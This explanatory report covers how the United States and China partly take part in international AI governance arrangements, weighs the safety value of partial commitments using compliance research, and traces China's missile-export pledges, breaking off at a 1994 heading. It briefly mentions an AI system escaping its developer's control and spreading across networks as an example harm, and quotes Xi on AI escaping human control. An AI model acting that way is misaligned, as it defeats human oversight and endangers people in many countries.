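# Partial participation by rival powers in international AI safety regimes

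## What partial participation means and who is inside today's AI safety arrangements

Partial participation means that a state regularly engages with an international regime it has not fully joined. In September 1996, for example, the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Three years later the Senate rejected ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a signed treaty as binding. The government still kept to the halt in testing it had begun in 1992, so it acted much like a member of the treaty without legally being one.

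The designer of an AI safety regime faces a similar problem with two rivals at once. Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and neither government has shown much interest in binding rules that the other helped to write. A designer who wants both countries inside will probably have to accept something short of membership from one of them for at least some years. Either country may be the one outside. China is outside a European AI treaty that the United States signed in 2024, and the United States is outside an AI organisation that China and 28 other states founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

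### What a full member accepts, and what a state can accept instead

A regime is the set of rules, bodies and habits that states use to manage one danger, with or without a treaty. Full members accept all of the regime's obligations and whatever checking it provides, have a vote, and can be penalized. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good yardstick because it has all of these elements. Its members must destroy any chemical weapons they hold and never make more. Each has a vote in the conference that runs the regime; one vote per state is the usual arrangement, according to *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024). International inspectors visit the sites that members declare. In 2021, after investigators had blamed Syria's air force for chemical attacks, the other members suspended Syria's vote.

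Leaving a treaty takes time too. According to United Nations guidance on treaty practice, a state that has ratified a treaty must follow that treaty's rules on withdrawal. Most forms of participation short of full membership have no such rules to slow an exit.

The lightest form of participation is the unilateral pledge, in which a state publicly promises, outside any treaty, to follow a rule and can withdraw the promise at any time. A state that pledges to follow an existing regime's guidelines without becoming a member is called an adherent.

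A state that signs a treaty without ratifying it commits itself a little further. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) distinguishes "simple" signature, which must be followed by ratification, from "definitive" signature, which binds a state at once. Large security treaties nearly always use the simple kind. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified has one duty, which is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It can end that duty by announcing that it no longer intends to join. Some signatories also apply a treaty provisionally before ratifying it, but they may stop at any time unless the treaty provides otherwise.

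An observer may attend a regime's meetings and can usually speak, but has no vote and accepts no obligations. A technical dialogue is a regular exchange between experts, official or unofficial, on how to measure, test or prevent a danger. It can run between governments that agree on almost nothing else, because no participant has to agree to any rules. An incident channel, narrower still, is an agreed line for one government to tell another quickly about a dangerous event, and it carries a small obligation to use the line when such an event occurs.

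| Form | What the state commits to | What others learn from it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | Whatever it promised, in its own words | What it chooses to publish | A new announcement, or quiet neglect |
| Unratified signature | Not defeating the treaty's purpose | Little, unless the treaty's bodies are already at work | Notice that it will not ratify |
| Observer status | Nothing beyond the rules of the meeting | Its positions and its delegates' questions | It stops coming |
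| Technical dialogue | Turning up, and any agreed terms of exchange | How the other side's experts test and measure | Either side cancels the next round |
| Incident channel | Prompt notice of agreed kinds of event | News of particular events, if the sender uses the line | Silence, often without any announcement |
| Full membership | All the regime's obligations | Regular reports, and inspection results where inspectors exist | Formal withdrawal on the treaty's terms |

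These rows describe different kinds of participation, not successive levels of it. A pledge can severely restrict conduct without giving the other side any way to verify compliance, while experts in a technical dialogue may learn a great deal about each other even though their governments promise nothing. States also hold several of these positions at once, sometimes in competing regimes.

### The summit declarations

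Today's AI arrangements fall well short of the chemical weapons regime. The two powers' positions as of December 2026 are as follows.

| Arrangement | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | None |
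| A Coruña military-AI declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Binding on parties once in force; not yet in force |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against the panel's appointments; may attend the Dialogue | May attend the Dialogue | None |
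| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founding member | A treaty that sets up an organisation |

The series of general AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain. The declaration that governments signed there gave neither power anything specific to do, but it is still the text in which the two come closest to a common view of the danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that works on the risks of superhuman AI, quotes the central passage, according to which many AI risks are international by nature and so "best addressed through international cooperation".

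Six months later, China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by developers of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability at the time. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed just before the Paris summit of February 2025. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, reported that the organisers had added the two names to the official website two days before the summit without announcing it.

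The United States and China reversed positions at the Paris summit. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special envoy and signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not sign. There was hardly a safety rule for the United States to reject by not signing. Many of the Chinese attendees Geopolitechs spoke to thought the summit had moved from safety towards development and innovation, and Vice President Vance's speech attacking European regulation of technology startled some of them.

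Both powers again backed the same declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. The National (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations supported it on the day India announced it; a few weeks later the Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), put the total at 91. Safety, listed as secure and trusted AI, is one of the declaration's seven themes, alongside economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. Its preamble is about sharing benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Critics found the declaration too generic to protect anyone, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), and it contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitment to regulate.

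China joined the declarations at the first, third and fourth of these summits, and the United States joined at the first, second and fourth. Neither country's duties changed when it joined or stayed out. Whether a country joined a declaration is therefore weak evidence of whether it is participating in a safety regime or refusing to. The declarations are still of practical use because a negotiator can quote a rival's agreed words back to it.

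### The military declaration that both powers declined

Military AI has its own series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the "call to action" from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the outcome but China did not. Neither country endorsed the text from the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, this was the first time that neither had endorsed a REAIM summit's outcome.

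The A Coruña text was more specific than the summit declarations on civilian AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a report from Reuters, lists some of its 20 principles: human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That last condition gives states wide latitude to withhold information. The text also didn't compel anyone, since REAIM (2026) only invited states and companies to act on the principles "as applicable". Even so, just 35 of the 85 states present signed at the close. Others signed later, bringing the list on Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page to 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine. More than 60 had backed the Seoul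 text.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays an explanation of both refusals by Jin Liang, a reporter at the *Beijing Daily*. Jin attributes the American refusal to a wish to protect a military lead and to write rules only among allies. The *Beijing Daily* is a Communist Party newspaper, so this claim deserves the same skepticism as any rival's account of the other side's motives. Jin is more useful on China's refusal, attributing it to a fear that vague principles would lock in the advantage of the states that moved first, and to a wish for room to catch up. Jin also points to a problem for both powers, which is that military AI is secret, so outsiders could hardly verify compliance and each government has reason to worry that the other would sign and then cheat.

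If that is right, better drafting alone would not have persuaded the two to join. But this is one journalist's reading, and the episode also fits a simpler explanation, which is that a government has nothing to lose by skipping a non-binding text it expects nothing from.

Although China turned down the joint declaration, the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, a senior arms-control official in the foreign ministry, told the summit that China would not engage in an AI arms race with other countries and would keep its policy transparent. These unilateral pledges did not define an arms race or name a body to which China would report, but an observer who looked only at the list of endorsers would have missed them.

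### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states, has produced the only treaty meant to bind governments in how they use and regulate AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Of these, only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

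The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union is not a member state of the Council, so all three of those are still missing. Until they arrive, the United States is a signatory to a treaty that binds nobody. Its participation is even more limited than it is on nuclear testing, where a monitoring network has been running for decades.

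China is absent because of the convention's signing rules rather than a policy decision. Until the convention enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft it may sign. China did not help draft it, so it can join only after the convention is in force and only if invited.

Ratification would also settle little about frontier models. The convention lets each party either apply its obligations directly to private companies or take other appropriate measures. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the obligations, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Since private companies build the frontier models in the United States, the effect of American ratification could vary considerably depending on which option Washington chose. The convention has no inspectors and would rely on parties to report on themselves. It covers human rights,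 democracy and the rule of law, which overlap only partly with preventing a catastrophe.

### The United Nations bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year it summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and other interested parties, with its first sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

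The United States voted against the panel's appointments in February 2026. China has long said it wants AI governance to run through the UN, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which MIRI quotes, supported discussions there on a new international institution. Despite this difference in attitude, the two powers have the same status. Every UN member may attend the Dialogue, so neither can be fully outside it, and attending commits neither to anything. The UN bodies might provide a shared account of the evidence, which experts on both sides could use as a basis for their arguments.

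### China's organisation in Shanghai

The United States, usually an insider in these arrangements, is outside the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

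WAICO has the outward structure of a regime. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an account by a European project that follows standards policy in China. Any state may join, and the Council may admit any non-member state as an observer. If both sides agreed, the United States could therefore attend WAICO's meetings without accepting any obligations.

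There may not be much safety work to observe. SESEC's three listed priorities are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of technology with buyers, and supporting the UN. Yet on 17 July, the day after the signing, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could escape human control, and called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the translation MIRI gives. A safety regime would need monitoring and early warning, but neither is among the three priorities. The organisation was still settling its leadership in August, so it may still add them. For now, China is also the only member with companies near the frontier, which limits what any rules among the 37 members could achieve.

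The founding agreement promises to keep AI "safe", but the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) point out in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that Xi's speeches use the word to cover national security as well as the proper working of the technology. An American and a Chinese official could therefore both sign up to "AI safety" with quite different dangers in mind.

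Opinions differ on what WAICO is for. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents it as a response to calls from developing countries, and reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. SESEC sees it as part of a years-long effort to build an alternative to existing rules, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards. China's exclusion from Western arrangements may also have contributed, although the timing is only consistent with this and doesn't prove it. After the Paris summit, five months before Li's proposal, Geopolitechs reported a worry among Chinese experts that being left out of arrangements such as the network of AI safety institutes would push China to create its own system.

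The two camps overlap. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention. It also endorsed the A Coruña declaration, as did the WAICO states Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal.

### No full membership to measure against

None of these arrangements combines binding AI obligations for states with outside checking. The European Union's AI Act is binding law backed by fines, but it is the internal law of a union that neither the United States nor China can join. It still applies to American and Chinese companies that place AI systems on the European market, so these developers can be subject to enforceable rules even though their governments are party to none.

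This makes "partial" participation hard to define for AI. China is a full member of WAICO, but nothing in the organisation's announced work limits the models that Chinese companies build. The United States has signed but not ratified a convention with more legal content. A rival that joined neither but maintained a reliable incident channel might be doing more to prevent a disaster than either country.

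A designer who describes a rival's offer as partial has to define full participation by stating which acts the regime forbids, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. Otherwise no one can tell how far the offer falls short, and the rival can reasonably ask what exactly it is declining to join. The unfinished rules also give the designer something to bargain with, because a power that joins now, on whatever terms, can still help write them.

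## How to work out what a rival's participation adds

After deciding what full participation would require, a designer needs to estimate what a rival's smaller offer is worth. The first step is to name the harm the regime is meant to prevent. "AI risk" is too broad, because a country can contribute heavily to one danger and hardly at all to another. A usable description would be a terrorist group downloading an openly released model and using it to make a pathogen, or an AI system escaping its developer's control and spreading through other countries' networks.

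The designer then needs to know the rival's share of the conduct that causes the harm, though how much that share matters depends on the danger. If a country makes a tenth of the world's risky missile exports, its restraint can remove roughly a tenth of the danger from them. But anyone can copy a capable AI model once it is available to download, so a rival that withholds nine such models and releases one may reduce the danger very little. Withholding all ten may also achieve little if companies elsewhere release equivalents.

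Finally, the designer has to say whether the rival's participation should bring restraint, information or a faster response. Restraint means that the rival does less of the harmful activity. Information helps other countries protect themselves even if the rival carries on as before. A faster response doesn't prevent accidents, but it limits the damage from them. A government that mainly wants early warning of accidents needn't spend years bargaining for the rival's signature. If it wants fewer dangerous releases, it shouldn't accept a hotline in place of restraint.

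### Safety value

The safety value of an arrangement is the reduction in expected harm that the rival's participation causes, less what the participation costs:

Safety value = (H₀ − H₁) + I − C

H₀ is the expected harm if the rival stays out, and H₁ is the expected harm once the rival has changed its conduct because of the arrangement. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people counts as 100 deaths. I is the value of what others learn, and C is the cost. Giving prompt warning of an accident is a change in the rival's conduct, so the designer should count it in H₁ and not again in I.

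Information has safety value only if somebody acts on it. A rough estimate of that value is the chance that the information changes a decision, multiplied by the harm that the better decision would prevent. By this measure, a dialogue that only confirms what both sides' experts already believed adds little.

The drawbacks of a rival's participation are easier to overlook than the benefits. Experts who explain how they test a model for dangerous abilities may teach the rival how to produce those abilities. Concessions made to win the rival's participation can create new dangers. Governments may put off protective measures while talks continue. A rival that already enjoys some of a regime's benefits also has less reason to join fully, although this matters much only if full membership was realistic.

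The formula covers harm to everyone. Officials in Washington or Beijing will also care about national advantage, which they can assess separately. If they mix the two, they may reject an arrangement that makes both countries safer because it reduces one country's lead.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a country makes 20 risky transfers of missile technology in one decade, pledges to stop, and makes 8 in the next. Its diplomats take credit for the whole drop of 12.

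Five of those 12 transfers would have ended anyway, because the customers had run out of money. Another supplier took over 2 others, so those buyers still got their missiles. The pledge prevented 12 − 5 − 2 = 5 transfers, less than half of the apparent improvement.

Suppose each transfer carries 4 units of expected harm, so preventing 5 averts 20 units. The country also shares export records, which have a one-in-ten chance of helping others avert 30 units, so they are worth 3. The arrangement's disadvantages come to 19 units. Its safety value is 20 + 3 − 19 = 4, so it is just worth having. Crediting the pledge with preventing all 12 transfers would have given 32.

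The result depends heavily on a number that nobody can observe, which is how many transfers would have ended without the pledge:

| Would have ended anyway | Prevented by the pledge | Harm averted | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 12 | −4 |

An error of two transfers is enough to make a harmful arrangement look worthwhile. Errors can also hide a success. If the country made 20 transfers both before and after the pledge, but had been on course for 30, the pledge could have prevented as many as 10 even though the record showed no change. Anyone judging China's pledges on missile exports has to make the same subtractions from a much less clear record.

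### Why a high compliance rate proves little

If the pledge in the example had allowed up to 10 transfers a decade, the country would have complied perfectly with 8, even if all 12 of the lost transfers had ended for reasons unrelated to the pledge. Because a compliance rate only compares a state's conduct with a rule, it doesn't show safety value, which depends on how that conduct differs from what the state would otherwise have done.

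Scholars of international law and politics have argued about this since the 1990s. One side, which its critics named the managerial school, thinks that states mostly intend to keep their agreements. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) argued that nobody can verify the overall level of compliance empirically, so it is an assumption rather than a finding that states generally comply, or that they cheat whenever it benefits them. Chayes and Chayes preferred the first assumption. They thought states usually break agreements because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the means to carry it out, or because social and economic conditions have changed beyond their control. Their remedies were clearer rules, technical and financial help, better dispute settlement, and openness about what each party is doing. They distrusted punishment because retaliation over a minor breach can start a long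 cycle of retaliation.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied for the enforcement school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accepted that compliance was generally good but thought this was little evidence that states could do without enforcement. They imagine a school board member comparing orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

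Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both countries could largely keep to such limits by following their existing plans.

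Downs and colleagues used a simple model to explain why deeper agreements should need more enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. Each would gain in the short run by cheating, but is deterred by the prospect that the other will raise its own tariffs in response. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to retaliate for ever can protect a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern is a problem for partial participation, because the other members usually have less to take away from a state that has joined less of a regime.

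World trade rules developed roughly as the model predicts. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic. The school's example of an ambitious agreement without enforcement is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which tried to limit warships. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers came close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced. Ambiguous drafting or lack of means is unlikely to explain all of these discrepancies.

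But some treaties are also hard for the enforcement school to explain. The treaties that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and cut long-range nuclear arsenals made deep reductions with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that they have no easy answer to this, though they suggest that the agreements may have been less deep than they looked, because the Soviet system that would have kept those weapons was collapsing. That may well be true, but if a critic can always redescribe a successful deep agreement as shallow, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

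For someone designing an AI arrangement, the dispute mostly affects how to respond to a rival that falls short. Technical help may solve the problem if Beijing or Washington misses a commitment because it can't see what its own companies are doing, but it won't remove the temptation if a breach offers a military or commercial gain. Today's AI commitments provide very little evidence either way, since most of them, like the Bletchley Declaration, are too vague for a state to be tempted to break them.

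### The argument over the IMF's Article VIII

The best-known attempt to separate the effect of a commitment from the kind of state that makes it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Members that accept the article must let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. Members that aren't ready can stay on transitional terms for as long as they like, which makes them partial participants of a sort. Acceptance is permanent, and the IMF neither rewards it directly nor usually punishes a breach, so any effect should come mainly from the commitment itself.

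Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, using a logit model to estimate the probability that a country restricted payments in a given year. After she allowed for economic conditions and for how long the country had gone without restrictions, a country on transitional terms had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 per cent for an otherwise similar country that had accepted Article VIII. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country's last restriction, and had almost vanished by the sixth year. Simmons concluded that commitment constrains governments because breaking a public legal promise damages their reputation with investors.

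Using the same data, Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that the proportion of countries with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before they signed, dropping from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF had been encouraging countries to drop their restrictions first and sign afterwards. So most of the states that signed had already decided to behave as the article required. This is screening, in which an agreement attracts states that would have complied anyway, and their compliance then looks like the agreement's influence.

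Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The people who take it differ from those who don't, so comparing the health of the two groups says little about the drug. Controlling for measured differences helps, but a government's commitment to open markets, for instance, is hard to measure. In simplified form, her model has two parts:

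Tendency to sign = measured causes + μ

Tendency to restrict payments = measured causes + ε

Here μ and ε stand for everything the researcher can't measure, and she estimated the second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories. If μ and ε are unrelated, the ordinary comparison is sound. But among signatories she found a correlation of about −0.53, which means that the unmeasured conditions that led states to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. Once she allowed for this, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the original estimate to selection.

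Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that an agreement can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that expects to comply may sign, and its signature may later hold it back in a crisis. They also found technical faults in von Stein's model and showed that most of the gap between the two results came from other modeling choices, especially how each model treated time. When they removed the correction for selection from her model, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 points to 14.

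They instead used matching, pairing each country that signed with one that did not sign but had behaved the same way for the previous four years and was similar in wealth, trade and other respects. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from about 4 to 43 points, partly because they could match fewer than 50 of their 66 signatories. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured, so it can't rule out the hidden causes von Stein had in mind.

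A later re-analysis supports part of each position. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) allowed for hidden causes but relaxed the rigid assumptions that Simmons and Hopkins had criticised. They found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by an average of about 6 percentage points among the countries that signed, and that the effect lasted at least a decade. They estimated that signing would have lowered the chance by about 10 points among the countries that had not signed. They read the difference as screening, since the states that stayed out would have had to change more.

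This is probably the most reliable of the four estimates, but it depends on the model's assumption that the number of neighbouring countries that have signed affects a state's restrictions only by making that state more likely to sign. That assumption is doubtful because Simmons found that governments tend to copy their neighbours' restrictions directly.

Four analyses of much the same data, covering more than a hundred countries over three decades, produced peak or average effects ranging from about 6 to 27 points. A designer of an AI regime, with one rival and perhaps a few years of patchy evidence, should expect a wide range rather than a single number. The Article VIII effect may also be larger than anything to expect in AI. Currency restrictions are visible, the IMF publishes data on them, and investors can punish a government by moving their money elsewhere. No comparable group of outsiders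 watches what happens inside an AI laboratory and can punish a government for it.

The dispute also affects when a designer should start measuring. Simmons and Hopkins point out that a state may change its conduct before signing because it intends to sign. A baseline taken on the day of signature would miss that improvement. For example, most cuts in the ozone-damaging chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out came before ratification. Downs and colleagues treat this as a sign that the protocol was shallow, but states may have made some of those cuts to prepare for it. A baseline from before the negotiations would include such early changes, but it could also credit the talks with changes that had prompted the rival to negotiate, so it is sensible to measure from both baselines.

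Screening can be useful even if the arrangement never changes a rival's conduct, because what it reveals about the rival counts as information in the formula. Von Stein suggests that investors could learn something from a government's acceptance of Article VIII because qualifying for it took real political effort, which deterred governments that didn't mean to comply. By the same reasoning, a rival reveals much more about its intentions if it has to pass a domestic law or open a facility to visitors before it can take part than if it only has to send a delegate.

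### Whether stricter terms drive states away

A designer who accepts the argument about depth will want demanding terms but will worry that the rival won't agree to them. Many scholars have assumed a simple trade-off between depth and breadth, in which more demanding agreements attract fewer states. Downs and colleagues describe a Mediterranean pollution plan on which states reached consensus by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping, after which pollution got worse.

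The evidence for a general trade-off between depth and participation is weaker than this account suggests. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many states ratified each of more than 200 global environmental treaties and examined separate features of depth. Treaties with specific obligations, such as numerical targets for cutting emissions, attracted fewer states. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Treaties that offered financial or technical assistance attracted more states, as did those with procedures for settling disputes.

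If the same held for AI, a negotiator could insist on monitoring without losing the rival, and would do better to concede on how precise the targets are. That conclusion calls for caution because the study includes only treaties that governments concluded, which leaves out any negotiation that collapsed over inspections. Environmental monitoring also rarely exposes military secrets, whereas access to a frontier AI laboratory might. And the study counts ratifications, but an agreement could attract 150 countries and still fail if the one missing state builds half of the world's most dangerous systems.

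The trade-off also depends on everyone accepting the same terms. Bernauer and colleagues note, from earlier theoretical work, that it disappears if members may set their policies at different levels. This is the best theoretical argument for partial participation. Willing states can keep strict rules among themselves while a rival accepts lighter ones, so they don't have to weaken the rules for everyone to suit the most reluctant state. The argument fails if the willing states would relax their own conduct because the rival has easier terms. In AI that could happen quickly, since American and Chinese companies compete directly and each country's developers can point to the other's freedom when they resist rules at home.

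### Questions to put to any proposed arrangement

A designer can ask the following questions about an offer from either power. It helps if different people answer them, including some who did not negotiate the deal.

1. Which harm should this reduce, and how much of that harm comes from conduct the rival controls? If its government can't direct the companies or military units concerned, its promise covers less than it appears to.

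2. What will the rival do differently in the first year? The answer should name an act, such as delaying a release or reporting an accident. If nobody can name one, the case for the arrangement rests entirely on information.

3. What was the rival going to do anyway? The most useful evidence dates from before the talks, and includes budgets, draft laws, company plans and the trend in its past conduct. The rival's own account of its sacrifices is less useful, because it has a reason to exaggerate them.

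4. Who else could supply the same thing or take the same risk? Another country's companies may replace whatever the rival gives up, and the rival may itself move to a neighbouring activity that the text doesn't cover.

5. Which decision would the new information change? A testing team might alter its methods, for example, or a government might delay a deployment. The people who make that decision should say in advance what they would need to learn.

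6. What does the arrangement cost, and would the rival have accepted more? This includes whatever leverage remains for full membership, which depends partly on the benefits that members can withhold from outsiders.

7. What would the rival gain by breaking its word, what would it lose, and how likely are others to notice? An arrangement can work for years simply because no serious temptation has arisen.

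8. How far would the estimates have to be wrong before the safety value fell below zero? In the invented example the answer was one transfer. With a margin that small, it may be better to start with a version that costs less, or to set a date on which the concessions end unless both sides renew them.

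## Unilateral pledges: China and missile exports

China has never belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group whose members restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. But between 1992 and 2000, it promised the United States three times that it would follow some of the group's rules. None of these promises was a treaty, and China made each one in exchange for something. Since then, China has cancelled one sale and probably shipped a batch of missiles in retaliation for an American arms deal, and its companies have continued some exports.

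### What the regime restricts

Seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. It now has 35 members, according to a reference page of the same name by NTI, an American non-profit organisation. The members apply common guidelines to a shared list of goods, known as the annex.

Category I of the annex covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems and the factories that make them. The founders chose these figures to define a missile that could deliver a nuclear weapon. Members should almost never approve a Category I sale, and should never export a factory. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, many of which have civilian uses, and members judge these exports case by case. In 1993 members also agreed to refuse almost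 any sale of a missile of any size if they believed the buyer intended it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The regime has no inspectors and no penalties. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and the others can only raise questions, as the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) explains. But a 1990 American law requires the president to sanction foreign companies that knowingly trade in controlled missile technology, unless he waives the penalty. Chinese companies therefore faced American sanctions for breaking the rules of a group that China hadn't joined.

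### Missiles built for export

In the 1980s the Chinese government cut its spending on weapons and told its arms factories to earn their own money. In 1984 the aerospace industry began to develop the M-9, a missile with a range of 600 km, purely for sale abroad, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with Chinese and American officials. A shorter-range missile, the M-11, followed. Meanwhile an army-owned trading firm sold Saudi Arabia about 30 older missiles, which could fly 2,650 km, for close to $3 billion.

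The United States discovered the Saudi deal in 1988 and tried to prevent another. That September the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited Beijing and received a private assurance that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. In return he offered to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites, for which Chinese companies charged $15 million to $30 million each. American officials hoped this income would replace what China earned from missiles. But Carlucci hadn't asked what China meant by "intermediate-range", and American officials spent the next two years trying to find out whether the assurance covered the M-9, which China had already contracted to sell to Syria.

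### February 1992: the guidelines without a list

In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over M-11 equipment sent to Pakistan, and blocked exports of satellites and fast computers to China. It offered to lift the sanctions if China adhered to the MTCR. Secretary of State James Baker obtained a spoken promise in Beijing that November, but China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, insisted on saying that China "intends to observe" the guidelines rather than "will observe" them. Baker later wrote that Qian seemed to be tactfully admitting that someone in China's defence industry might cheat.

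Many in Congress wouldn't accept another spoken promise, so President George H. W. Bush asked China's premier for a letter. It arrived in February 1992 according to Medeiros, or in March according to the U.S. State Department. China pledged in the letter to follow the MTCR's original guidelines and parameters, and the United States lifted the sanctions in March.

Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to apply the guidelines to the M-9 and M-11. Years later he acknowledged there had been no agreement on the M-11. China advertised that missile as carrying 800 kg for 290 km, just short of the 300 km threshold, and Chinese officials relied on those figures. But a missile flies further with a lighter load, and American officials relied on the M-11's ability to carry 500 kg for 300 km.

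For a few months China seems to have kept its promise, even as the United States interpreted it. It cancelled the M-9 contract with Syria, although Syria had paid a deposit, and held back the M-11s that Pakistan had ordered. Then in September 1992 Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan for $5.8 billion. Two months later China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to 1998 Senate testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center.

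Medeiros thinks the shipment was probably retaliation. The United States had said in a 1982 joint communiqué with China that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and the F-16 deal exceeded both. Some Chinese officials and analysts argued that if Washington could interpret its 1982 promise so loosely, Beijing could do the same with its promise on missiles. The argument is self-serving, but it reflects how Beijing saw the bargain. China's restraint depended on American policy towards Taiwan, though nothing in the wording of the missile pledge indicated this.

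### October 1994: "inherently capable"

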